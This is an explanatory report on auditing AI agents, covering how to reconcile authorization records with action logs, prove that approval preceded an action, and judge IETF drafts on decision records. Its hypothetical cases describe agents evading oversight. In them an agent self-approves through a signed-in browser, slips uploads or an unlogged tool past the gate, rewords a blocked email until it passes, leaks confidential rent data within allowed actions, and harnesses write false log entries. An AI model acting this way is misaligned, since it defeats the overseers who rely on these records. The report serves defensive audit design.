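After a run, an auditor can check whether the agent stayed within its authority by comparing the authorization record with the action log. Auditors call this reconciliation. They match the records entry by entry and look for anything that appears in only one. Before starting, they have to decide exactly what they are testing.

### Settling the claim before reading the records

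The firm in Zhao's example states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't test that sentence as it stands, because it leaves open what counts as approval, which months it covers and which records would settle it. Zhao calls a claim auditable once it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records needed, each with a named writer, which the auditor must be able to obtain
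- a decision rule for turning those records into a verdict

Before accepting an engagement, professional auditors similarly check whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can get the evidence. A claim like "our agent is safe" fails these checks before anyone opens a record. Setting the rule in advance also stops either side from choosing one to fit the records.

Zhao rewrites the firm's statement as a claim about one month:

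```
policy    P-7, version 3
actions   emails with an attachment that the agent
          sent outside the firm
period    1 to 31 March 2026
records   agent log       written by the agent
          grant log       written by the authorization server
          delivery log    written by the mail gateway
```

Policy P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant that names the recipient and includes the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

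The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one of these emails broke the policy. It is supported if every email complied and there is evidence that the records captured all of them. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Rewriting the claim also changes its meaning. The new version excludes emails without attachments, so pasting an entire lease into the body of an email would not count against it. It is stricter about approval, because a click in the chat window does not count as a grant. An auditor could therefore find the March claim supported even though unapproved emails went out, or contradicted even though a person had agreed to every email. Readers need the rewritten claim to understand the verdict.

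### Matching in both directions

Financial auditors test a ledger separately for occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) and completeness (whether every event was recorded). ACCA, an international accountancy body, explains that the tests run in different directions. An auditor tests occurrence by picking sales from the ledger and looking for the supporting invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. The auditor tests completeness by starting with customer orders and tracing them forward to the ledger.

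An auditor can't find a sale that is missing from the ledger by checking more ledger entries. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US regulatory standard for sampling in public company audits, an auditor looking for omitted sales should sample from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents.

For an agent's emails, the gateway's delivery log can play the part of the shipping documents. The grant log adds two more comparisons:

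| Start from | Look for | What a missing match may mean |
|---|---|---|
| An email in the agent log | Its delivery in the gateway log | The email never left (occurrence) |
| A delivery in the gateway log | Its entry in the agent log | The agent log is incomplete, or someone else sent the email (completeness) |
| An email the agent sent | A grant that covers it | The email broke the policy, or the grant log is incomplete |
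| A grant | An email that used it | Nobody used the permission, or no log captured the email |

A pile of unused grants may show that the firm permits more than the agent needs.

Software can make all these comparisons for every entry if the records share an identifier for each email. Without one, the auditor has to match emails by recipient, hash and time, which becomes unreliable if the agent sends the same file to the same person twice within a minute.

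### The March emails

Zhao constructed this case as a teaching example and did not run an agent. Zhao considers the claim under five states of evidence. The last column gives the verdict an auditor would reach on the whole month from that row's evidence alone.

| State | Evidence | Finding on the email | March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration only | None | Undecidable |
| B | Email tx-19: all three records agree | Met P-7 | Undecidable |
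| C | Email tx-23: a confirmation in the chat, but no grant | Violated P-7 | Contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31: missing fields and a lost grant log | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| E | A fourth email that the signed agent log lacks | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In State A, the configuration includes an approval step, but the auditor can't tell whether anyone used it or whether the agent sent anything in March.

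In State B, three writers recorded the same email on 4 March:

```
10:02:11   authorization server   alvarez approved grant g-5531
10:02:14   agent                  sent tx-19 under g-5531
10:02:15   mail gateway           delivered tx-19
```

The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three records. Because the gateway computed its own hash, the auditor knows the delivered file was the one alvarez approved. This is strong evidence about tx-19, but the March claim needs the same result for all the other deliveries.

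State C is the 6 March email to a press address, which alvarez confirmed in the chat window without a grant. P-7 accepts only grants, so the email violated the policy. This violation contradicts the March claim. The IETF draft on agent identity also treats a chat confirmation alone as insufficient authorization.

This verdict depends on a complete grant log. Because P-7 allows people to approve batches in advance, the log must cover the whole period when someone could have issued a grant for this email, not only the minutes before it was sent. Zhao stipulates that the log was complete for that period.

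In State D, the agent log contains neither a grant number nor the identifier that links the email to other records. The authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. No surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, but a grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be an error. Financial auditors make the same allowance. The PCAOB notes that a recorded payment with no evidence of approval may still have been properly authorized.

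A firm could exploit this allowance, because losing a grant log can turn a contradicted claim into an undecidable one. Zhao therefore recommends reporting the lost log as a separate failure. PCAOB also asks auditors to consider whether the reason for missing documents affects their view of the risk of fraud or the integrity of managers. Its test for whether to keep looking is whether the conclusion would change if the unexamined item turned out to be bad. For tx-31 the conclusion would not change, because tx-23 has already contradicted the claim. If every other email had complied, the auditor would need to look for other evidence about tx-31.

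In State E, the agent log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so the auditors can't call it a violation until they know who sent it.

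### Why contradiction is easier than support

One email was enough to contradict the claim about March, but perfect records for another email did not support the claim. Zhao uses a simple model to show that this imbalance holds in general.

In the model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party may leave actions out of its own records, but it never records an action it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. In the model, a grant approved from a signed-in account counts as approved by the account's owner. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

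The same-records lemma deals with two possible histories that leave identical records. Suppose emails a and b have valid grants and email c has none:

```
            emails sent   agent log   claim
history 1   a, b          a, b        true
history 2   a, b, c       a, b        false
```

A rule that uses only the agent log has the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict for both. Because "supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

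The gateway log would distinguish the histories, because email c appears in it only in history 2. Finding c there would prove that the agent sent it, and a complete grant log with no grant for c would then prove the violation.

One such email is enough to contradict the claim, because the claim is about every email. For tx-23, the gateway shows that the email left the firm. The agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it, since under the model no entries are invented. A complete grant log would contain any grant that covered the email, and this one contains none. The claim is therefore false in every history that fits these records.

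To support the claim, an auditor has to rule out every hidden violation. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another in which the agent also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of its log. If the independent records would be the same in both, the lemma applies and no sound rule can return "supported". The same reasoning covers approvals. If only the agent recorded that a person approved an email, the records could be identical in a history where nobody approved it.

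Signing the agent log doesn't help distinguish the two histories, because the signatures would verify in both. Tamper-resistant logs have the same limit. Surapani and colleagues report that the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for these.

An auditor may learn little from a contradicted claim about how well the firm's approval process works, because one exception among thousands of emails contradicts the claim just as hundreds would. Financial auditors often ask instead whether the rate of exceptions is tolerable. PCAOB gives 5% or less as a reasonable limit in one example where the auditor wants a high degree of assurance. The firm could make a similar claim, such as "at least 95% of these emails had a grant". Testing that claim would require a different decision rule, but the auditor would still need an independent count of the emails.

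### Testing the model's assumptions

The results about support still hold if the agent can invent entries, because invention only adds to the histories that could have produced a given log, which makes support harder to establish.

The result about contradiction is more fragile because it assumes that the audited party never invents actions. In State E, Zhao doesn't attribute the fourth email to the agent because the gateway shows a shared account. If tx-23 came from the same account, only the agent's own entry connects it to the agent. A faulty harness could have logged a person's email as the agent's, and Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can write false entries that pass verification. Without the assumption, the verdict on tx-23 would be undecidable until the gateway identified the sender.

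Errors in the independent records can mislead the auditor. The auditor may wrongly find that the claim is supported if the gateway fails to log an unapproved email, or wrongly find a violation if the authorization server loses a valid grant. The auditor therefore also has to check that these records are complete, perhaps by looking for gaps in their serial numbers or sending test emails to see whether they appear.

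The writers in the March case are also not fully independent, because the same firm employs the teams that export the gateway log and the grant log and the team that runs the agent. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which covers audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Auditors must test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces, or test the company's controls over it. Evidence auditors obtain directly is also more reliable, so an outside auditor would do better to query the gateway than to accept a file from the IT team.

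The assumption about approvals may be the weakest for AI agents. If an agent controls a browser in which alvarez is signed in, it might be able to click the approval button itself. The authorization server would then record the grant as alvarez's approval, even though P-7 excludes grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the model gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for support. An independent gateway log is of limited use if the agent can send email without going through the gateway. Zhao also has not tested how well auditors can apply the method. In the proposed test, researchers would plant known violations in complete records and then delete fields, entries or whole logs. They would count correct verdicts and false findings of contradiction, and time each check.

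### The verdict on a single action

Zhao's method extends a framework that Nian and colleagues developed for judging one action at a time. They write a full audit verdict as:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

The table applies its five parts to tx-23.

| Part | Question | Answer for tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | What happened? | The agent emailed an attachment to a press address |
| *c*, the context | In what circumstances? | After a chat confirmation; any earlier attempts are unknown |
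| *ν*, the policy verdict | Did it comply? | It violated P-7 |
| *r*, the responsible party | Who or what was responsible? | The agent sent it; whether alvarez shares responsibility is open |
| *σ*, the integrity of the record | What protects the evidence? | The agent log is signed and hash-chained, but nobody outside the firm holds a copy of its final hash |

Context can change how an auditor interprets an approved action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's attempt to send an email. The agent then changes the content, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the approved email can't tell whether the agent sent it normally or found a way around the policy.

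Nian and colleagues argue that a verdict lacking any of the five parts is incomplete or untrustworthy. This standard is reasonable for holding someone to account, but an auditor can establish that tx-23 violated P-7 before anyone determines who was responsible. They do not formally prove that five parts are enough, and they have not yet produced a full verdict on any working system.

Their framework covers structural policies, which a program can check from recorded fields. One example is a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. The result is "comply", "violate" or "undecidable", which they write as ⊥. For a policy π and an audit record *L*, they prove that:

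if a field that π requires is missing from every relevant entry in *L*, then π(*L*) = ⊥

If a log contained every call to `send_email` but not the recipients, an auditor couldn't use it to tell whether the law firm's agent wrote only to the outside lawyer, or whether it followed any other rule about recipients. The firm could start recording recipients for future emails, but no later analysis could recover the old ones if no trace of them existed anywhere.

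Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a deep result". It follows almost directly from their definition, which treats a policy as decidable only when every required field is available. That definition is too strict for some violations. Suppose an email to a journalist has no recorded hash, but a complete grant log shows that nobody approved sending that journalist anything. No hash could make the email compliant with P-7, so the auditor can report a violation without it. When a policy requires several conditions, a missing field can prevent the auditor from confirming compliance, but one failed condition is enough to show a violation.

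### Policies that a log settles in part

An earlier method handles such cases by judging each condition separately. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, treat each condition as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm removes whatever the log can settle and returns the rest of the policy:

reduce(log, policy) = what remains to be checked

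If the law firm's policy had three conditions, the result for one email might be:

```
condition                              log       remains
the recipient is the outside lawyer    true      no
a grant covers the email               true      no
the email is for the lease renewal     unknown   yes
```

Someone still has to judge the purpose of the email. If the recipient had been a stranger, the whole policy would have been false and nothing would have remained to check. When more records arrive, the auditor can run the algorithm again on the remaining policy. Garg and colleagues prove that each run finishes, that the remaining policy always gives the same answer as the original, and that it contains only conditions the log couldn't settle.

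This output is more useful than "undecidable" alone. For tx-31, the auditor would know to look for a grant that covers the email. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) makes a related distinction between strong and conditional compliance when logs of business processes are incomplete. An auditor might report that tx-31 complied if the lost log contained a matching grant.

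Garg and colleagues also distinguish several reasons why a log may not show whether a condition is met, and these reasons call for different responses. On 10 March, nobody can know whether the agent will meet a deadline of 31 March, so the auditor has to wait. If another department holds the grant log, the auditor can ask for it. If the log omits past events, waiting won't help, and the auditor needs another source. Conditions about beliefs or purposes need a person's judgement.

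The algorithm assumes that new records never reverse a condition that the log has already settled. If an auditor later discovers that a grant was forged, the earlier result no longer holds and the check has to start again.

Garg and colleagues examined how far this method could automate checks under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Its privacy rule has 84 clauses about sending patients' information. They estimated that a program could settle every condition in 17 of these clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In the remaining 43, people would have to judge more than 20% of the conditions. Even the automatic checks can depend on the sender's labels for a message's contents and purpose. If a hospital employee labels a marketing message "treatment", the program will use the wrong purpose.

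### What the comparison cannot settle

A grant can show that alvarez's account approved a recipient and a file, but not whether alvarez opened the file, understood its contents or noticed the recipient's name. The chat confirmation for tx-23 has the same limit. An auditor could ask alvarez, but the PCAOB doesn't consider questioning a company's staff sufficient evidence on its own that a control worked.

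Comparing fields is also not enough to check rules about meaning, such as Zhao's example of a ban on disclosing identifying information. A person or a language model could read each attachment and judge whether it breaks the rule, but the verdict would then depend on that judgement as well as on the records. Two careful readers might disagree about whether a flat number and a move-in date identify someone. Nian and colleagues leave open which rules of this kind a program could ever decide from an audit record.

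An auditor also can't match an action that left no entry anywhere, such as an upload by a script that the harness doesn't track. The firm can reduce this risk by using a sandbox to block every route out except the mail gateway. The auditor would then have to check the sandbox's settings for all of March, because a route that was open for one afternoon could have allowed an unlogged upload.

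## Proving that permission came before the action

An authorization record and an action log can match in every field even though the agent had no permission when it acted. In Zhao's March case, a person's approval of an email was recorded three seconds before the email was sent, but the two times came from clocks on different machines. If the authorization server's clock was four seconds behind the other, the person approved the email one second after it was sent. An auditor has to establish both that the permission covered the action and that it was in force when the agent acted.

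### How a matching permission can mislead

Suppose an auditor examines the law firm's records in April. The agent log shows that the agent emailed the unit-7 summary to the outside lawyer at 14:20:31 on 6 March. The authorization server holds a permission for exactly that. Any of these histories could have produced the match:

| What happened | Permission at 14:20:31 |
|---|---|
| M. Ortiz approved the email at 14:20:00 | In force |
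| An administrator noticed the email at 15:10 and added a permission for it | None |
| A permission ran out on 5 March, and an administrator renewed it on 9 March | Expired |
| A permission covered only emails without attachments until an administrator widened it on 9 March | Too narrow for this email |

If the server keeps only the latest version of each permission, the auditor can't tell whether permission was granted before the action or added afterward. A creation date would help, but an administrator who can edit a permission may also be able to edit its date.

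Ortiz could have refused the email at 14:20:00, before it was sent. The firm may be happy to approve it afterwards, but by then it is too late for anyone to refuse it.

### Correspondence and precedence

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, distinguishes correspondence from precedence. Correspondence means that two records agree about what happened, for example because both contain the same hash of an email. Precedence means that the order of a decision and its effect has been established. If an auditor matches the hash in the server's record of an approval with the hash in the mail gateway's record of a delivery, this shows that the records correspond, but not that the approval came before the delivery.

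B proposes that systems label a record "correspondence-only" when they have no evidence of whether permission came before the action. B argues that without this label, developers must either claim too much or report nothing, and that in practice they claim too much. B gives no figures for this.

A signature on the approval may not prove that the approval came before the action. If the server signs the record when it makes the decision, the signature covers that decision. If it signs only when an auditor retrieves the record, the signature shows what the database contained that day. A hash chain fixes the order of its own entries, but the server's chain has no entry for when the gateway sent the email.

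A single party that observes both the decision and the action can establish which came first. The firm's own gate can do this if it both approves and sends emails. If the firm approves an email but another company's gateway sends it, neither company can observe both steps. For that case, B describes a causal route and a temporal route to establishing the order.

### A value that the email must use up

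In the causal route, the authorization server creates an unpredictable value when it makes its decision, and the action can't happen without that value. Suppose another company runs the mail gateway, which refuses any email that arrives without one:

```
server's clock
14:20:00   approves one email and creates value 7f3a...c25e

gateway's clock
14:17:31   receives the email with value 7f3a...c25e,
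           marks the value as used and sends the email
```

The gateway's clock is three minutes slow, so the email appears to have left before Ortiz approved it. The auditor can still work out the order without either company having to trust the other's clock. To send the email, the gateway needed a value that the server created only after Ortiz approved it. Nobody could have guessed that value earlier, so the approval came before the email.

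The gateway must accept the value only once. Otherwise, the agent could send a hundred emails on one approval, and every one would come after the decision. Tying the value to a hash of the request, as Fatmi does in Faramesh, would stop the agent from using it for a different email, but not from sending the same one twice.

According to B, an auditor can later verify the order from the two records alone. This holds only if the gateway can't send an email without the value. Otherwise, it might send the email at 14:05, receive the value at 14:20 and then write it into its record. The two records would look the same as if the value had arrived first, so the auditor also has to test the gateway or inspect how it works.

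The causal route also shows nothing about how long the agent waited. Suppose it crashed before sending the email:

```
6 March,  14:20   the server creates the value, with no expiry
13 March, 09:00   the firm changes its outside lawyer
27 March, 11:05   the agent restarts and emails the summary
                  to the former lawyer, using the value
```

The value was genuine and unused, and the approval came before the email. The email therefore passes the causal test, just as one sent 31 seconds after the approval would, even though the permission was three weeks old and the reason for it no longer applied.

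B therefore requires a limit on how long each value stays usable. With a one-hour limit, the gateway would have refused the email on 27 March. Checking the limit requires a clock, but not a very accurate one. A three-minute error can reverse the recorded order of two events 31 seconds apart, but it makes no practical difference when checking whether a three-week-old permission has expired.

The limit should also follow from a rule that the firm sets before the run, because a rule written afterwards might have been chosen to excuse the delay. The firm might allow three times the expected length of a task, so an approval given at 14:20 for a 20-minute task expires at 15:20. An auditor can then ask whether the multiple was sensible and whether 20 minutes was a fair estimate. If the firm had recorded only "expires 27 March, 12:00", the auditor would have nothing to judge that time against.

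Time limits can also be too short. B cites a measurement, reported on an IETF mailing list, in which a deadline cut off roughly three-quarters of long-running work. An auditor who relied on that deadline would have flagged many normal operations as violations.

### Timestamps from outside

In the temporal route, each company has an outside service timestamp its record. For the law firm's email, the true sequence might be:

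```
14:20:00   the server approves the email
14:20:04   the outside service timestamps the approval
14:20:31   the gateway sends the email
14:20:33   the outside service timestamps the gateway's record
```

The timestamp on the approval proves that the approval existed by 14:20:04, but not when the email left. If the gateway's record had no outside timestamp, the auditor would have to accept whatever time the gateway had written. B therefore considers the temporal route reliable only when both the approval and the gateway's record have outside timestamps.

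Even two timestamps leave a gap, because each gives only a latest possible time:

approval existed by 14:20:04

gateway's record existed by 14:20:33

Both lines would also be true if the gateway had sent the email at 14:15 and waited until 14:20:33 to have its record timestamped. Besides two timestamps, B's condition requires the sending system to obtain its timestamp at the time of the effect. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the gateway can't send first and get the timestamp later. Like the causal route, this route depends on how the gateway works.

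Timestamps make a stale permission easier to spot. The auditor checking the 27 March email would see the three-week gap in the dates.

Neither route detects when permission is withdrawn between the approval and the action. If Ortiz withdraws permission at 14:20:15, the approval still came before the email at 14:20:31. A gateway could catch this by checking with the server that the value is still valid. An auditor checking later needs a record of the withdrawal.

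### Recording decisions instead of actions

Because action logs leave out refused requests and unused permissions, B wants the authorization server to write and sign a record of every decision. On the afternoon of 6 March, those records might be:

```
14:02   delete unit-7           refused
14:20   email unit-7 summary    allowed once, until 15:20
14:50   email unit-8 summary    allowed once, until 15:50
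15:50   email unit-8 summary    expired unused
```

If the agent sent only the unit-7 summary, an action log would have one entry for all of this. B requires systems to protect records of refusals as carefully as records of approvals. In B's experience, people need refusal records most often, but systems are least likely to keep them.

B applies the same reasoning to anything that might never finish. Suppose the agent asks to email a third summary and Ortiz never answers. A system that records only outcomes will have no entry, so the auditor can't tell a request that is still waiting from one that was never made. B's rule is to write a record on entering each state that an auditor may need to know about, such as "waiting for approval". If no other record follows, this one remains as a named party's claim that the request is still waiting.

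Such a record doesn't show progress. An agent may truthfully record that it has started summarizing the leases and then stall, leaving the same records as an agent that is still working. B rejects having the agent repeat the entry at intervals, because a missing repeat could mean either that the agent had failed or that it had finished and the final record was lost.

Decision records exist only for requests. If a script uploads the leases to an outside website without requesting authorization, the authorization server makes no decision and signs no record. B acknowledges that the method offers no evidence about systems that never request authorization. An auditor could find the upload only in a record of actions, such as a network log.

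### Gates that enforce and gates that advise

The refusal at 14:02 shows that unit-7 survived, but only if the gate could stop the deletion. B distinguishes "fail-closed" deployments, in which the component that decides also controls the action, from advisory ones, in which another system can act regardless of the decision. Uchibeke and Fatmi use "fail closed" more narrowly, for a gate that blocks actions when it can't reach its policy.

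| Decision record | If the gate enforces | If the gate only advises |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00, deletion refused | The agent couldn't delete the file through the gate | The agent may have deleted it at 14:02:03 |
| 14:20:00, email allowed | The email had to wait for the decision | The email may have left at 14:19:40 |

The decision records would be identical in both columns. B therefore requires each record, or a declaration that governs it, to specify whether the record's producer also enforces the decision. If the gate enforces its decisions, a refusal is strong evidence, because no action should follow it. If the gate only advises, the auditor has to check what happened to the file.

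The firm writes that declaration about its own system, and B warns that it must be true in operation. The declaration may be true for only some actions, since a gate on tool calls can miss actions a script takes. The firm would therefore need to specify which routes the gate covers.

### An architecture with four kinds of record

In May 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, proposed a wider set of records, which includes changes to permissions after they are first granted. They work at Ericsson and at Fraunhofer SIT, a German institute for security research. Their four record types, applied to the law firm, are:

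| Record type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Ortiz asks for a summary of unit-7 |
| Action | Events at the point where an action takes effect | The agent emails the outside lawyer |
| Delegation | One party passing authority to another, with its scope and limits | The agent lets a sub-agent read unit-7 |
| Authorization transition | Grants, approvals, narrowing, withdrawal and expiry | The permission to send email expires |

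The user's system, the agent and each outside service keep records of their own behaviour. A shared identifier links the records, and each record can also refer to the event that led to it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026, revised draft of September) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. With records from all three, the user could find out which of them departed from the request and whom to ask for a refund.

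The drafts are unclear about who writes the action records. In their overview, Kühlewind and Birkholz say the agent does. Elsewhere, they place the records at the boundary where the action takes effect, and expect services to record the requests they observe rather than the agent's account of them. For the law firm's email, an auditor would much prefer the gateway's record to the agent's.

Kühlewind and Birkholz keep the audit store, which holds the records, separate from the agent because an outsider can't hold an agent to account using only the agent's own records. They also trust the store only partially, so auditors can check its contents against the services' own records. For consequential actions, auditors can also check them against a transparency log, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each record.

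Such a receipt could serve as an outside timestamp in B's temporal route, since it shows that a record existed by the time the log registered it. But Kühlewind and Birkholz let systems register records "as soon as network conditions permit". If the server registers an approval an hour late, the receipt can't show that the approval came before an email sent during that hour.

The September revision also lets each agent run its own audit store and exchange records with the agents it deals with. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in whoever operates the agent. They don't claim to solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of operators colluding across every role.

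### Reconstructing the permission in force

Kühlewind and Birkholz treat authorization as a state that changes over time. Each transition record contains the permissions before and after a change, what triggered it and who was responsible. For the law firm's agent on 6 March, a simplified sequence might be:

```
     time    trigger      before         after
1    09:00   grant        nothing        read
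2    14:20   approval     read           read, email
3    15:20   expiry       read, email    read
4    16:05   withdrawal   read           nothing
```

To find the permission in force at a given time, an auditor takes the last change at or before that time and reads its "after" column:

permission(*t*) = "after" state of the latest change with time ≤ *t*

At 14:20:31 the latest permission change was the approval, so the agent could read leases and send email. At 15:40 the latest change was the expiry, so the agent could only read. An auditor who looked at the permissions left at the end of the day would wrongly conclude that the agent had never been allowed to do anything. An auditor who listed everything the agent had been allowed to do that day would wrongly treat an email sent at 15:40 as authorized.

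The method depends on a complete sequence of records. If the expiry record were missing, the formula would give "read, email" for 15:40. The auditor might still notice the gap, because the approval ends with "read, email" and the withdrawal begins with "read". But there is no such mismatch if the missing records cancel each other out. If an administrator allowed deletions at 11:00 and forbade them again at 11:05, and both records were lost, the remaining four records would still fit together. The auditor would then wrongly treat a deletion at 11:02 as a violation.

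Clock errors also affect whether an auditor can show that an action came before the permission expired. If the gateway logged an email at 15:19:58 and the permission expired at 15:20:00, the auditor can rely on that order only if the clocks agree to within two seconds.

The sample records that Kühlewind and Birkholz provide show how easily the order can go wrong. All three share one identifier:

```
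10:00   agent-42 creates a calendar event, citing
        permission to write to the calendar
10:01   agent-42 gives a sub-agent permission to send email
10:02   the user adds permission to write to the calendar
        to an existing permission to read it
```

Kühlewind and Birkholz include the sample records only to illustrate the formats and may not have meant them as a single run. If they are read as a single run, the records agree about the user and the permission, but the agent wrote to the calendar at 10:00, two minutes before the user approved it. The agent also passed on a permission to send email that none of the samples gives it. An auditor couldn't report a violation yet, because the agent might have held both permissions under earlier grants. But the auditor would have to look for those grants, because the action record's citation of a permission doesn't prove that the permission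 existed at 10:00.

### Two drafts and a proposed working group

Both proposals are individual drafts that the IETF has not adopted, and they may change or lapse. B, who works for 11 AI Blockchain Developments, is the sole author of the draft on decision records. The draft builds on experience with a working authorization system and on mailing-list discussions, but B reports no test of the method. A patent disclosure with royalty-free terms covers some of the draft's contents.

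B wrote the draft to prepare for a proposed IETF working group called AUDIT. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session in May to form that group, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

The IETF then scheduled AUDIT for a "birds of a feather" session, a format it uses to discuss possible new work, at its San Francisco meeting on 14–20 November. The agenda set aside ten minutes for Kühlewind to present the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing, and half an hour for debate on the group's scope and charter. It excluded presentations of draft solutions. The working group was still only a proposal when the meeting opened.

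## When combining the two records hides failures

Much of the work in an audit comes from reconciling two records. The auditor must match entries through a shared identifier, allow for differences between clocks, and investigate entries that appear in only one record. Writing permission and action into a single record avoids most of this work, and several designers of agent gates favour it. But the same component can then write both halves of the record, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the record is accurate.

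### The case for a single record

In Uchibeke's gate, a single function returns both the decision and its signed log entry. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, go further and put everything about an action into one entry with eight fields. Five of them cover the action itself. For the law firm's email, they might contain:

```
request     email unit-7 summary to outside counsel
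policy      lease-email, version 12: escalate
approval    m.ortiz, 14:20:00
execution   send_email called, 14:20:31
effect      mail server accepted the message
```

The other fields list the material the agent had read, the software versions in use and any agent that delegated the task. An auditor can see the full detail and the order of events in one place, without having to match entries from two records.

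In tests on simulated agent activity, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched these entries for particular policy decisions, and every result was relevant. When they searched unstructured text logs, only about one result in 77 was relevant. The recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

An action log without decisions also doesn't show which of four histories Fatmi lists took place: a rule permitted the action, no rule covered it, a person approved it, or the enforcement failed. Decision records can distinguish among the first three. They also allow what Fatmi calls replay. If the law firm tightens its email policy in April, it can run the March requests through the new rules and list those it would now refuse, without resending anything.

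*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also notes that after an incident, a security team often has to piece together what an agent did from incomplete logs scattered across several systems. It proposes a structured record for every decision, "complete by construction". Such records would still miss any action the agent takes without a decision.

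### Reading "allowed" as "done"

Fatmi's log contains only decision records. It deliberately excludes tool calls and their effects, on the principle that every effect must follow from a recorded decision. This principle holds only if nothing can bypass the gate.

Suppose the law firm keeps no other log. In March, it tells the agent to email a rent notice to 40 tenants, and a script that the agent started also uploads the leases to an outside website:

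| Event | Gate's log | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rent notices | 40 emails allowed | The mail server delivered 37 and rejected 3 |
| Upload of the leases | No entry | 300 files left the firm |

Anyone who reads "allowed" as "done" will report that all 40 tenants received their notice and that no files left the firm. Both claims are wrong, although every entry in the log is accurate. Fatmi accepts that the log can't show whether other systems complied with a decision.

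Fatmi could measure how many actions ran without authorization only because the test software also monitored the component that carried them out. An auditor with only the gate's log would count no unauthorized actions, however many there were.

The word "completeness" can mislead. Uchibeke lists it as a property of a gate, but uses it to mean that every valid request receives a decision. The design assumes that the harness always calls the gate, and a call that skips the gate gets neither a decision nor an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues rule out completeness as a goal. Their recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, but these were all changes to entries it had already written.

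The firm can stop people misreading "allowed" by having the mail tool write a separate outcome entry after each attempt. An allowed email with no outcome entry would then show up as unfinished. The firm needs a second component that logs what leaves its systems to find the upload. Zhao cites the aider experiment as evidence, in which a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28 omissions and fabrications that the harness's own hash chain had missed.

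### Events that no rule mentions

Some systems log an event only if a rule refers to it. Whoever writes the rules then also decides what the log can contain, perhaps without realising it.

The law firm's rules might cover only `read_file`, `send_email` and `delete_file`, with the harness set to log calls to those three tools. Suppose the agent then discovers and calls a new tool, `create_link`, which makes a document available to anyone with the web address. The rules don't forbid the call, and the harness doesn't log it. Because the same oversight left the tool out of both the permissions and the log, an auditor who compares them finds nothing wrong. A gate that refuses unlisted tools and records each refusal, as Uchibeke's does, would avoid this particular failure.

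Administrators can also switch off log entries on purpose. SELinux, a security system for Linux, enforces rules about which programs may use which files, and normally logs each access it refuses. An administrator can write a "dontaudit" rule so that SELinux still refuses the access but doesn't log it. The manual page *audit2allow* (Srivastava and Walsh, 2010) suggests this for refusals that don't stop a program from working.

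Suppressing log entries for routine refusals is a reasonable way to reduce clutter, but it can hide a change in behaviour. Suppose a law firm's agent has a search tool that tries the personnel folder 200 times a day and is refused each time. If an administrator suppresses those entries, the log will also omit a later attempt by the agent to open a salary file there. A daily count of suppressed refusals would take almost no space, and a jump from 200 to 900 would give someone a reason to investigate.

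Missing fields cause the same problem as missing entries. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a log that records only each action, its time and whether it was permitted. A lawyer could use it to establish that a message went out, but not whether the message contained legally protected data or left the controlled environment.

The best remedy is to log actions at points they all have to cross, such as the edge of the network, whether or not a rule applies to them. The firm can label entries that match no rule and have someone review them. The first use of `create_link` would then at least appear as an unknown kind of connection.

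### Misuse within the rules

A firm that receives too many false alarms may have its monitor skip any action the gate has allowed, using the authorization record to filter the action log. The monitor then can't detect that a permission was too broad, because it never checks the actions the permission covered.

Suppose the law firm's agent may read any lease and send calendar invitations to tenants. While arranging a meeting about unit-7, it copies the rent for unit-8 into the invitation. The monitor examines neither the reading nor the invitation because the gate allowed both. The firm's report therefore shows no violations, even though the tenant of unit-7 has received a neighbour's confidential terms.

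Uchibeke states that the gate doesn't protect against harmful side effects of actions the agent is authorized to take. It also doesn't assess the content of what an agent sends. A monitor that relies on the gate's decisions has the same two limits.

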